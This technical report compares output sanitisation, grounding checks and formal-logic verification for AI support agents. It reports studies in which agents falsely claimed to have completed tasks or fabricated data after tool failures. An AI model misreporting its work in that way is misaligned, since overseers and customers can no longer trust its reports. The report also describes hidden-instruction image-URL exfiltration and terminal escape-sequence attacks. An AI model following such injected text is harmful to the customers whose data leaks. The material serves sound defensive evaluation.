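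AWS's definition of an address excludes a city or country mentioned alone, and its definition of a name excludes names that are part of an organisation's name. A reply about an order from "Maria Lopez Plumbing" could reveal the customer's name as a result. Seven of the eleven types of sensitive data that Larson and Leach recorded, including place of birth, religion and health status, were not covered by any of the four detectors.

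A language model told to look for such details can find more of them. On the group that Vats and colleagues rated most sensitive, which includes religion and medical information, GPT-4.1 had 74% recall and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 77%, compared with 7% for Presidio. A longer list of types still doesn't fully solve the problem, because the judge's occupation, business and village identify her only in combination.

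### When masking removes what the customer needs

Masking can also make a correct reply useless. If a customer asks where the shop sent the return instructions, "We sent them to {EMAIL}" doesn't help. Showing only part of a number doesn't always avoid this. AWS's filter recognises card numbers even when only the last four digits are present, so it may mask the useful part of "We refunded your card ending in 4327".

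Identical tags also cause confusion. In a summary of a dispute between two customers, both names would become {NAME}. An AWS news post describes numbered tags such as [NAME-1], which could distinguish the customers, but the user guide shows tags without numbers.

According to *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025), Google's DLP and Presidio treat any match to a known pattern as sensitive, regardless of context. They would therefore mask the shop's own support address unless the developer added an exception.

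When Larson and Leach cleaned their documents for release, they replaced most sensitive details with realistic invented ones, because blacking out a date of birth, for example, makes any question about that date unanswerable. In tests on 445 CVs, the replacement didn't change how a model classified any document. This works well for research data but would be dangerous in a live reply, where a customer might write to an invented email address. A shop would do better to decide which details each customer may see and mask only the rest.

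### Making text safe for the program that receives it

Text that is harmless to a reader can still be dangerous to software. *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, security guidance from the OWASP community, defines the problem as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a model's output before it reaches other components. Since a person who writes a prompt can influence the output, OWASP recommends that applications treat the model like any other user and not trust its text.

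The problem fell from fifth place to tenth in the 2026 edition of OWASP's list of ten risks. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the security vendor Invicti, the entry's scope grew, but it fell because other risks became more urgent. The ranking is based three quarters on a community vote and one quarter on 7,714 recorded incidents, so tenth place doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

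The right defence depends on where the text is going:

| Destination | What can go wrong | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Web page | The browser runs code in the reply | Encode special characters |
| Database | A customer's name changes the command | Send values separately from the command |
| Tool | A field is missing or has the wrong type | Validate against a schema |
| Chat window that loads images | An image address carries data to a stranger | Allow only approved addresses |
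| Terminal | Hidden characters change what the operator sees | Remove control characters |

Encoding for a web page replaces characters that have a special meaning in HTML. For example, `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as "<" instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Unlike masking, encoding doesn't have to detect an attack, because it converts every such character, so it has no recall to measure. However, it works only for its intended destination, so HTML encoding does not protect a database.

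For databases, OWASP recommends parameterised queries, which send the command and the values separately, so the database never treats a value, such as a customer's name, as an instruction. Parameterised queries don't help if the model writes the whole command. In one OWASP scenario, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table, and the model writes a query that does so. Running the query from an account without permission to delete tables would prevent this.

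A schema lists the fields an output must contain and the values each may take. For a refund tool, it could require a four-digit order number and an amount below $500. An output whose amount is not a number would fail this check, but a refund for order 4418 instead of 4417 would pass, even though order 4418 belongs to another customer.

URL filtering matters because some chat windows load images automatically. A web page might contain a hidden instruction telling the model to add an image to its reply, with the customer's home address in the image's URL. When the chat window requested the image, it would send the home address to the attacker's server without the customer clicking anything. Masking might not help, because the attacker can tell the model to encode the address first. A list of approved sites would block the request however the address is encoded. The developer can also set a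 content security policy, which tells the browser which sites a page may load content from.

Terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, have a similar weakness, because certain invisible character sequences can move the cursor or overwrite a line. GCVE's *CWE-150*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes a 2026 case in the AI agent OpenClaw. Untrusted tool descriptions could carry such sequences into the prompt that asks a person to approve an action, so an attacker could change what the person saw before approving it.

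### False answers that pass every check

Suppose the maker recalled the customer's kettle last week, and the agent replies, "The maker has not recalled this kettle, so you can keep using it." The reply is polite, contains no personal data and displays safely on a web page, so it passes a content filter, a masking tool and an encoder. If the shop requires a structured answer, `"recalled": false` also passes the schema, because the field allows that value.

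More accurate sanitisation wouldn't help. A masking tool that caught every piece of personal data would still pass the sentence about the kettle, because it doesn't check whether the maker recalled the product.

OWASP lists misinformation as a separate risk. It rose from ninth place to seventh in the 2026 edition, and Invicti reports that it ranked far higher in the incident data than in the community vote. To catch the false reply, a check would need to compare it with a source such as the maker's list of recalled products.

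## Hallucination safeguards that compare an answer with a source

A hallucination safeguard checks whether a source, such as a manufacturer's recall list, supports an answer. It needs that source as well as the reply, whereas sanitisation can work from the reply alone. OpenAI's guardrails toolkit has eight built-in checks, and the hallucination check is the only one that OpenAI describes as using a store of documents.

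AWS and OpenAI both document such checks in detail. With AWS's check, the developer supplies the source along with each reply. OpenAI's check searches a collection of documents for relevant passages.

### AWS's grounding and relevance scores

AWS's contextual grounding check takes a reference source, the user's query and the model's response, and gives the response two scores, according to *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*. The grounding score measures whether the response agrees with the source and adds no information beyond it. The relevance score measures whether the response answers the query.

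Suppose the source is a notice from the maker, which has recalled its K20 kettle but not its K10. The customer asks whether the recall affects the K20. If the check follows the pattern of AWS's own examples, it would score four possible replies like this:

| Reply | Grounding | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the maker has recalled the K20." | High | High |
| "No, the maker has not recalled the K20." | Low | High |
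| "The maker has not recalled the K10." | High | Low |
| "Our shop opens at nine." | Low | Low |

The check is also meant to catch subtler mistakes. In another AWS example, a bank charges 23.99% for late credit card payments, and the model gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes the answer as ungrounded because the source gives that figure for a different fee, an error that a simple text search for the number would have missed.

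The developer sets a minimum for each score, between 0 and 0.99. If either score is below its minimum, the guardrail blocks the response or, if the developer prefers, only reports the result. The relevance test is lenient because AWS splits the text into chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. For example, a reply that answered the recall question and then advertised an unrelated product would pass this test.

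AWS offers the check in two tiers, both of which support summarising, paraphrasing and answering questions. The Classic tier lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, so "I'm sorry to hear about the leak" could lower a reply's score. AWS does not support this tier for conversations. The Standard tier supports conversational replies and reasoning, and it scores differently worded replies with the same meaning more consistently.

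The kettle shop's agent therefore needs the Standard tier, but guardrails use Classic by default. Updating a guardrail without specifying the tier also returns it to Classic. The same reply can score differently in each tier, so the guardrail might start blocking polite replies even though nobody changed a threshold.

The source can contain up to 100,000 characters, the query 1,000 and the response 5,000. The source limit is enough for a recall notice and a returns policy, but probably not for a whole product catalogue.

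Marking text as the grounding source also exempts it from Bedrock's other filters, including the one for prompt attacks. If the shop used a web page as its source, those filters would not check the page for hidden instructions. The developer can prevent this by marking the text both as a source and as content to guard.

### How well AWS's check works

Amazon claimed at the launch in July 2024 that the check could cut hallucinations by as much as 75%, according to Tech Brew's *Amazon’s new safeguards aim to cut down on AI fictions* (2024). The figure comes without supporting detail and, even if it is right, doesn't measure how many sound replies the check would block.

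In Blue Guardrails' comparison, AWS's check was the most accurate of the six rival tools, at 62.3%, but that is not far above what a tool would score by flagging nothing. It also rates only the response as a whole, so an application can't use it to remove a single false sentence. Three of the rivals mark specific claims, but their F1 scores on that task were only 22% to 24%. A short recall notice would probably be easier to check than the long documents in that test.

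Conversations may also cause problems. *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, by the consultancy Caylent, describes a chatbot for a legal services firm. AWS's check did well on short, isolated questions, but the scores it gave fell as conversations went on, even for well-grounded answers. Caylent suggests that the growing amount of text made it harder to match an answer with its source. Use of the Classic tier might also explain the result, since AWS doesn't support that tier for conversations, but Caylent doesn't say which tier it used.

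Caylent switched to a Claude model as the judge and reports more stable scores. This is evidence from a real project, but Caylent gives no figures for either method, and stable scores are not necessarily accurate.

### How OpenAI's check works

OpenAI's check has three steps:

1. It searches the developer's document store for passages related to the agent's reply.
2. A language model judges whether the documents contradict the reply's factual claims or fail to support them. It returns a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1, and ignores opinions and questions.
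3. The check raises a flag if the confidence score reaches the developer's threshold.

OpenAI suggests a starting threshold of 0.7, and AWS suggests the same number for conversations, but the two thresholds work in opposite directions. Raising the AWS threshold blocks more replies because a high score means the reply is well grounded, whereas raising OpenAI's blocks fewer because a high score means the reply is probably wrong. A developer who switched from AWS to OpenAI and raised the threshold as a precaution would weaken the check.

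The check can also return a list of the unsupported statements and an explanation of its result. OpenAI recommends turning off this extra output in live use. Doing so cut the median response time by 40% on average in its tests.

### OpenAI's benchmark

OpenAI tested the check on 15 company filings, five each from Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, and 300 statements about topics such as revenue, executives and factories. The filings contradict or do not support 150 of the statements. The other 150 are either supported by the filings or contain no factual claim.

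| Model | ROC AUC | Precision at 0.80 recall | At 0.90 | At 0.95 | Median time | Slowest 5% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 34.1 s | 525.9 s |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.934 | 0.813 | 0.813 | 0.770 | 23.0 s | 59.3 s |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.870 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 7.1 s | 33.5 s |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.876 | 0.806 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 7.1 s | 43.2 s |

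The smaller gpt-5-mini was the most accurate model by ROC AUC, and gpt-5 was the least accurate. It was also the slowest, with one check in twenty taking almost nine minutes or longer. Even the default model's seven seconds would be a noticeable delay in a chat, because the check can't start until the agent has written its reply.

The precision figures apply to a test set in which half the statements were violations. With equal numbers of good and bad statements, a precision of 0.806 at a recall of 0.80 implies a false positive rate of about 19%. The precision formula then gives these results for 10,000 replies checked by the default model:

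| Share of replies that are false | False replies caught | Sound replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 963 | 81% |
| 20% | 1,600 | 1,541 | 51% |
| 5% | 400 | 1,830 | 18% |
| 1% | 80 | 1,907 | 4% |

If 5% of the shop's replies were false, more than 80% of alerts would be mistaken. Using gpt-5-mini would raise the share of correct alerts to only about 19%.

The actual share of false replies varies widely between applications. *RAGBench* (2024), a collection of question-answering datasets, found hallucinations in 1% to 20% of answers, with about 1% in its two financial datasets. GPT-4 labeled the answers, and it makes mistakes too. In Blue Guardrails' test on medicines, 24% to 65% of answers contained hallucinations, depending on the model that wrote them. At those rates, most of the check's alerts would be correct.

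OpenAI also tested single statements. A support agent's reply may contain five or six claims, so the false positive rate per reply could be above 19%.

### Larger document stores

OpenAI repeated the test with smaller and larger document stores. The 1 MB store held three filings and the 3 MB store held all 15. The larger stores also held unrelated financial documents.

| Model | ROC AUC at 1 MB | 3 MB | 11 MB | 105 MB |
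|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 0.847 | 0.854 | 0.814 | 0.866 |
| gpt-5-mini | 0.939 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.909 |
| gpt-4.1 | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.846 | 0.837 |
| gpt-4.1-mini (default) | 0.914 | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.802 |

OpenAI's commentary conflicts with this table in several places. OpenAI describes gpt-5 as dropping significantly at larger scales, but gpt-5 had its best score with the largest store. OpenAI calls gpt-4.1-mini the most stable model, but its score fell the most. OpenAI also writes that the effect of size becomes less severe beyond 11 MB, but the default model's score fell more between 11 MB and 105 MB than between 1 MB and 11 MB.

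With 300 statements, each ROC AUC has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so gpt-5's variation may be due to chance, but the default model's fall from 0.914 to 0.802 is probably real. The first column is harder to compare with the others because three filings can't support every statement that 15 filings support, and OpenAI doesn't explain whether it changed the statements or their labels for the 1 MB test.

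Median times for the two GPT-4.1 models stayed near seven seconds at every store size. With gpt-4.1, however, the slowest 5% of checks took at least 16 seconds with the smallest store and at least 127 seconds with the largest.

OpenAI recommends concise, authoritative sources over large, noisy ones, and its figures for the default model support that advice. The kettle shop should have the check compare answers with its recall notices and returns policy rather than with every document it has.

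In the full results, precision is identical at all three levels of recall for 8 of the 16 combinations of model and store size. Normally, catching more violations means accepting more false alarms. The judging model probably uses only a few confidence values, though this is an inference from the table. If it gives 0.9 to almost everything it flags, no threshold can separate the strong cases from the weak ones. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 might then change nothing, while raising it past 0.9 might turn off most of the alerts.

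### Outside tests of similar checks

OpenAI describes its test statements as carefully crafted, and errors that people or models create on purpose can be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, trained a detector that had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, a dataset in which a model had written false answers on request. No detector they tested reached an F1 score of 0.7 on datasets of natural errors.

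The difference was much smaller for a language model instructed to act as a judge, the method closest to OpenAI's. On HaluEval, the judge had a recall of 87%, and its precision implies that it wrongly flagged about 24% of sound answers. On TRIVIA+, the team's own dataset of natural errors, its recall was 82% and it wrongly flagged about 29% of sound answers. Testing on crafted statements therefore probably overstates how well OpenAI's check works, but by less than the trained detector's drop in performance would suggest.

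The judge also did worse on longer sources. Its F1 on TRIVIA+ was 0.71 when the source had fewer than 1,000 characters and 0.62 when it had more than 5,000 (about two printed pages). People found the task difficult too. Trained annotators were individually right about 77% of the time, so the team collected up to six opinions on each sentence.

*HalluGuard* (2025) reports similar results for a different group of models. On a shared benchmark, its own detector and six other models, some specialised and some general-purpose, had balanced accuracies between 74.5% and 77.4%. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of sound answers that a check lets through. A check that scored 77% on both would have a precision of about 15% if 5% of answers were false.

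These tests suggest that OpenAI's 19% false positive rate is normal for this kind of check. A shop that blocked every flagged reply would probably withhold far more correct answers than false ones. However, none of the tests included OpenAI's check, and they used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

### Wrong, incomplete and missing sources

A grounding check measures only whether an answer agrees with its source, so the shop has to make sure that the source is correct. If the shop's copy of the recall list is a week old and the maker has recalled a kettle since then, the reply "The maker has not recalled this kettle" is wrong but still gets a high grounding score. A false reply that the kettle has been recalled would also get a high score if the source were a fake recall notice on a web page.

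An agent's own words can also end up in the source. Caylent's sample code uses the whole message history as the grounding source, which would normally include the agent's earlier replies. If the agent invented a two-year warranty in its first reply, that reply could count as support for the same claim in its third. A related problem can arise when agents share a memory. AWS recommends that when a check detects a hallucination, the system re-validate everything the agent saved during that session before other agents use it.

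OpenAI's hallucination check flags claims that the uploaded documents don't support, as well as claims they contradict, so a missing document causes false alarms. For example, if nobody uploaded a kettle's manual, the check would flag a correct statement about the kettle's capacity.

Developers sometimes overlook that a claim needs to be checked against a different source. OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024) shows how to build a check that scores each sentence of a support agent's reply against the company's policy articles. In one example, a customer dislikes the design of a shirt, and the agent offers a full refund because the order was less than 30 days old. OpenAI labels the reply accurate, but the customer never mentioned a date, and a returns policy can't contain the date of an individual order. To establish that the reply applies the policy correctly, the check would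 have to confirm the date in the order record.

Omissions can also mislead the customer. If the source describes both the returns policy and the recall, a reply that explains only the returns policy can be fully grounded, even though the customer doesn't learn from it that the kettle is dangerous.

### False reports of completed actions

Suppose the email tool fails, but the agent tells the customer, "I've emailed your return instructions." The safeguard has to check this claim against the execution record (the log of the agent's tool calls and their results), because policy articles and recall lists don't show whether the email was sent.

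*MCAIR* (2026) defines the problem formally. Let x be the task, τ the execution record and R the agent's final report. The function φ_exec is 1 if the record supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task, and 0 if not. The function φ_report is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if not. A report is false in this sense when

φ_exec(x, τ) < φ_report(x, R)

This happens only when the report implies completion and the record doesn't support it. The definition doesn't depend on whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

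Such reports occur in ordinary office tasks. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of queries during a Gmail clean-up and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sent an email saying a handbook was attached, although the tool call contained no attachment.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) has the most relevant figures for a shop. It covers 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight families of models. The test software checked whether the database ended in the right state. When agents failed at airline or retail tasks, they claimed success in almost half the cases, for example by confirming a refund that the database didn't contain. These false claims occurred in about one in ten of all airline and retail conversations.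 The share of failures in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

In telecom tasks, only 3% of failures included a false claim of success. The simulated customers in these tasks could check the system's state themselves, which may have discouraged false claims, but Advani cautions that one such domain isn't enough to prove the cause.

Advani had five language models read the conversations as judges, with several sets of instructions, and none had a ROC AUC above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. They tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the job. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models might do better.

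A simple classifier trained on word patterns was better at choosing conversations for human review. When it flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. Half of its flags were false alarms, though, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. For high-stakes uses, Advani recommends comparing the agent's claims directly with the state of the system.

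For the kettle email, a few lines of code could make that comparison. Before the reply goes out, the application could look for an email call in the current run, confirm that it returned a success message, and compare the recipient with the customer record. Other reports contain several claims that need separate tests. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes an agent that reports three emails from Alice about a deadline. The agent may not have called the email service, the service may have returned a different number of emails, or the emails may be about something else. A log is enough to check the first two points, but a person or a model has to read the emails to check the third.

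In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files. Code read the tool records and listed the files each agent had opened. A language model then compared that list with the agent's report, so it didn't have to infer what the agent had done.

In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not open every file. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. An agent is more likely to take shortcuts when reviewing files than when sending one email, so these rates don't apply to a support agent. A check that works claim by claim can't catch an unmentioned gap, because there is no false claim to find.

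Agents also invent data when a tool fails without reporting an error. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that contained no usable answer. If the result carried an error status, the model always reported the failure under the team's standard instructions. If the status was "ok" but the value read "[REDACTED]", 45.3% of its responses were dishonest. That figure includes responses that repeated the redacted text as the answer or gave a false reason for not answering.

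This finding matters for the masking tools in the previous section, because a guardrail that masks a customer record before the agent reads it produces this kind of result. The shop could reduce the risk by returning an error whenever masking removes the value the agent asked for. Sethi and colleagues also reduced dishonest responses by adding one sentence that told the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had succeeded. Across all the failures they tested, the rate of dishonest responses fell from 14.1% to 0.9%.

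A grounding check could catch an invented value if the developer used the tool result as the source. It would probably miss a response that repeated corrupted data, because the response and the source would match.

### Sanitisation and hallucination safeguards compared

A shop needs both grounding checks and sanitisation, because a reply that correctly quotes a neighbour's address from a customer record is grounded, and only sanitisation would remove the address. Both can also add fees. Bedrock bills each call to ApplyGuardrail by the amount of text, according to Mozilla's documentation page *Bedrock Guardrails*, and OpenAI charges extra for the file search that its hallucination check uses.

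| | Output sanitisation | Hallucination safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | The reply, and a list of patterns, categories or formats | The reply and a correct, complete source, plus the execution record for claims about actions |
| Tests | Whether the reply contains unsafe content | Whether the source or record supports the reply |
| Misses | False statements in polite, harmless text | Errors in the source, omissions, and false reports of actions if it has no execution record |
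| Costs | Lost details that the customer needed; little computing for patterns and encoding, more for trained models | Blocked replies that were correct; median delays of 7 to 34 seconds in OpenAI's test; work to keep the source up to date |

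## Checking answers against written rules with formal logic

Some answers depend on several conditions. For example, an employee's right to parental leave might depend on their hours and length of service. The contextual grounding check in AWS's Bedrock Guardrails would compare an answer about leave with a passage from the staff handbook. Automated Reasoning checks, another part of Bedrock Guardrails, compare the answer with logical rules and can prove that it follows from them. The proof is only useful if a language model has first translated the answer into logic correctly.

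### From a document to a verdict

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method. Language models first turn a policy document into logical rules, which people can review. The system then checks individual answers against those rules.

The rules refer to variables, such as the number of months an employee has worked. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, each variable has a name, a type and a description in plain English. A long document can produce a lot to review. An, Bayless and colleagues report in a later version of the same paper that one 274-page document became 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

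The system then checks each answer in three steps:

1. Several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and claims (the conclusions).
2. Software compares the translations. If too few of them agree, the check reports that the translation is ambiguous. By default, all three models must agree.
3. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, tests each claim against the rules.

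To test a claim, the solver searches for a case in which the rules and premises are true but the claim is false. If no such case exists, the claim follows from them.

### A leave policy with two conditions

Suppose the kettle shop gives its staff an agent that answers questions about leave. AWS's guide uses this rule as an example:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

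Suppose the shop adds a second rule, that anyone who doesn't meet both conditions is not eligible. The table shows the result when the agent replies "You are eligible" to four different employees. M stands for the rules, P for the premises and C for the claim.

| Employee's message | Logical relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm full-time and have been here 18 months." | M and P imply C | VALID |
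| "I'm full-time and have been here 8 months." | M and P imply not-C | INVALID |
| "I've been here 18 months." | M and P imply neither | SATISFIABLE |
| "I'm full-time and also part-time." | M implies not-P | IMPOSSIBLE |

The second rule is easy to forget because most people who read "full-time staff with over a year's service get leave" would assume that nobody else does. The first rule alone doesn't exclude anyone else, so without the second, the answer to the employee with 8 months' service would be marked SATISFIABLE instead of INVALID. AWS suggests that an application may send a SATISFIABLE answer with a caveat, so the wrong answer could reach the employee.

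A solver is most useful when rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior citizen has $35.40 to visit a park. Admission costs $35.75 with the usual senior discount. Buying credits reduces the discount but brings the total down to $35.34, so the visitor can get in. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the answer "No, $35.40 is not enough". Both had ruled out credits without calculating the price. The solver found the cheaper combination and returned SATISFIABLE.

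### Wrong answers that pass the proof

According to AWS's guide, the translation step may contain errors. The guarantee covers only the solver's step, which gives the right result if the translation is right.

Suppose an employee writes, "I've worked here full-time for 2 years. Can I take parental leave?" and the agent wrongly answers no. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that if a variable's description doesn't specify the unit, the translation may record tenureMonths = 2 instead of 24. Under the shop's rules, someone with two months' service is not eligible, so the check would apply the rules correctly to the mistranslated tenure and return VALID for the wrong answer.

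Using three translators reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. If all three record 2, the confidence score is 1.0, the highest possible. Yang's tests, in which two language models had many of the same misses, suggest that this could happen fairly often. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) also relies on agreement between repeated translations, because software requirements rarely come with a correct formal version for comparison. It found that repetition exposes hidden ambiguity. However, checking for agreement can't reveal a mistake that every translation shares.

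The check also treats factual claims in the conversation as true. If an employee exaggerates their length of service, the check can still label a "yes" VALID. The agent can introduce a false claim too, because AWS's system takes premises from answers as well as questions. If the agent writes, "Since you've worked here for 18 months, you qualify", the 18 months can become a premise even if the agent invented it. To catch either error, the application would have to compare the premises with staff records. LeanGuard avoids the problem for tool calls by taking its facts from the operator's own systems.

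Finally, the rules themselves can be wrong. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a policy that returned VALID when an assistant told a part-time employee with 8 months' service that they qualified for leave. The translation was correct, but the policy granted leave after 6 months and had no rule excluding part-time staff.

AWS's automatic repair tool deleted the 6-month rule and added one that excludes part-time staff. All four tests then passed. However, unless another rule grants leave to full-time staff, the repaired policy can no longer confirm a correct answer that an employee qualifies for leave. AWS warns that the tool changes rules to make the tests pass and can make a rule differ from the source document. A shop should therefore test cases where employees qualify as well as cases where they don't.

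### The changing meaning of 99%

VentureBeat's *For regulated industries, AWS's neurosymbolic AI promises safe, explainable agent automation* reports that AWS claimed at the preview in December 2024 that the check could catch nearly 100% of hallucinations. This figure would be the share of false answers that the check flags.

AWS made the check generally available on 6 August 2025. Its launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define "verification accuracy". In a shorter announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the check recognises 99% of correct answers. Neither page gives a dataset or a method, and "up to" makes 99% a maximum. AWS was still using almost the same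 wording in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*.

In November 2025, Bayless and colleagues reported "soundness" above 99%, which is a different measure again.

In a later post on policy refinement, AWS defined the advertised figure as the rate of correct findings "given an unambiguous translation". This definition excludes every case where the translators disagreed too much, and AWS doesn't say how many there were. A translation can also be unambiguous but wrong, as in the example of the two years' service.

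### How the paper defines soundness

In logic, a sound system never proves a false conclusion from true premises. An and colleagues use the word for a percentage:

soundness = 1 − (bad answers certified as VALID / all answers checked)

They chose this measure because the companies that use the check want to know how likely any given request is to receive a wrong approval. They acknowledge that a system can score better on it by withholding approval, so they also report recall, which here means the share of *correct* answers that the check certifies as VALID, not the share of violations it flags.

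The test used ConditionalQA, a public dataset of questions whose answers may hold only under certain conditions. The researchers started with 391 questions and answers about 59 documents. They created bad answers by removing a necessary condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. The final set had 377 correct answers and 186 bad ones, 14 of which were for questions that the documents couldn't answer. They ran each case three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had reviewed.

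With all three translators required to agree, soundness was 99.4% and recall was 14.9%. For every 1,000 answers with the same mixture of good and bad, the results would be:

| | Certified as VALID | Not certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 570 | 670 |
| Bad answers | 6 | 324 | 330 |

Only 6 of the 1,000 answers are bad ones that the system certified, which gives a soundness of 99.4%. But it certified just 100 of the 670 correct answers. The same results can therefore support very different descriptions of the check:

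| Possible meaning of "accurate" | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that don't certify a bad answer (soundness) | 99.4% |
| Share of bad answers that the check doesn't certify | 98.2% |
| Share of VALID results that are right | 94.4% |
| Share of all answers that the check classifies correctly as valid or not | 42.4% |
| Share of correct answers that the check certifies (recall) | 14.9% |

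Soundness can be high even if a check does nothing useful. A check that never certified any answer would score 100%. If 99% of an agent's answers were correct, a check that certified every answer would score 99%.

A VALID result could be more reliable in live use than in this test, where a third of the answers were bad. If only 5% were bad and the check had the same error rates, it would certify about 142 correct answers and one bad one in every 1,000, so over 99% of VALID results would be right. But it would leave another 808 correct answers uncertified. The application could ask the model to revise these answers or send them to a person, and An and colleagues describe such cases as deferrals rather than failures. A small shop would lose much of the benefit of using an agent, though, if someone had to review over 800 correct answers in every 1,000.

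### Comparison with other methods

An and colleagues compared the check with language models acting as judges, tools for detecting hallucinations and other systems that use formal logic. These results show the main trade-off:

| Method | Soundness | Correct answers certified | Bad answers certified, out of 558 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINC, another logic-based system | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1 |
| AWS's check, three translators agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
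| AWS's check, two of three agree | 99.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| AWS's check, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One judge with extended reasoning | 97.1% | 55.0% | 49 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 118 |

LINC had the highest soundness but failed to produce a verdict on 696 of the 1,689 decisions, compared with 5 for AWS's check.

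With a single translation, AWS's check performed much like the three judges. Requiring three translations to agree cut the number of bad answers it certified from 27 to 10, but also nearly halved the number of correct answers it certified. The comparison doesn't include a panel of judges strict enough to certify only 15% of correct answers, so it can't show whether formal logic makes fewer mistakes than equally cautious judges. Formal logic also has the advantage of identifying the rules behind a verdict, so a person can inspect them.

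The claim of more than 99% soundness is also less certain than it looks. Even if all 1,689 decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would still extend below 99%, from about 98.9% to 99.7%. The uncertainty is probably greater because each case appears three times.

The researchers made most of the bad answers by editing correct ones, and they acknowledge that these may not represent the mistakes language models make in practice. Chen and colleagues' detector did much worse on natural errors, and An and colleagues leave testing on such errors to future work.

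### Reviewing the rules and revising the answers

People can improve the results by correcting the rules. An and colleagues tried this with Ryanair's refund policy. Two of the automatically generated rules contradicted each other. One denied a refund to any passenger who didn't travel on a flight that operated, while the other granted a refund to passengers who were denied boarding. The original document listed denied boarding as an exception, but in a different section, and the system hadn't connected the two. The check returned IMPOSSIBLE for a correct answer about denied boarding and identified the conflicting rules.

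After several hours of human work, the system certified 45.5% of correct answers, up from 25.0%, and no bad answers, down from two. The test had only 62 cases, 18 of them bad, so the true share of bad answers certified could still be as high as about 15%. Only about a third of the cases were held out from the review process, which probably made the improvement look larger than it would be on new questions.

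The system can also send its findings back to the model that wrote the answer. For policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of answers certified as VALID from 9% to 46%. However, the same system provided the feedback and certified the revised answers, so the increase doesn't show how many of them were correct.

A small comparison with human labels is more informative. It used the 14 ConditionalQA questions that people had marked as unanswerable and allowed up to ten rounds of revision. AWS's check eventually certified an answer to one question, a panel of three language-model judges approved answers to nine, and a single judge approved answers to all 14. Asking a model to revise until a judge approves can therefore produce convincing answers to unanswerable questions.

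### Limits that AWS documents

AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* lists several limits:

- The check doesn't protect against prompt injection. It evaluates whatever text it receives, so AWS recommends using content filters as well.
- It works only in US English.
- It can't check a reply as it streams. The application has to wait for the complete answer and then for the check, which An and colleagues say takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.
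- A VALID result covers only what the policy's variables capture.

AWS illustrates the last limit with a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake, the check might return VALID. In the leave example, the agent might reply, "You are eligible, and your leave is fully paid." If the policy had no variable for pay, the proof would cover only eligibility. The result lists untranslated claims and untranslated premises in separate fields, which the application should read before treating the whole reply as proven.

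The overall result can also hide a contradiction with the policy. AWS uses the most severe finding as an answer's overall result, and it ranks an ambiguous translation as more severe than INVALID. So if one sentence is ambiguous and another contradicts the policy, the overall result is "ambiguous". An application that then asks the employee for clarification could miss the proven contradiction unless it checks each finding.

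The check is detect-only, even for INVALID results.

### What the 99% figure supports

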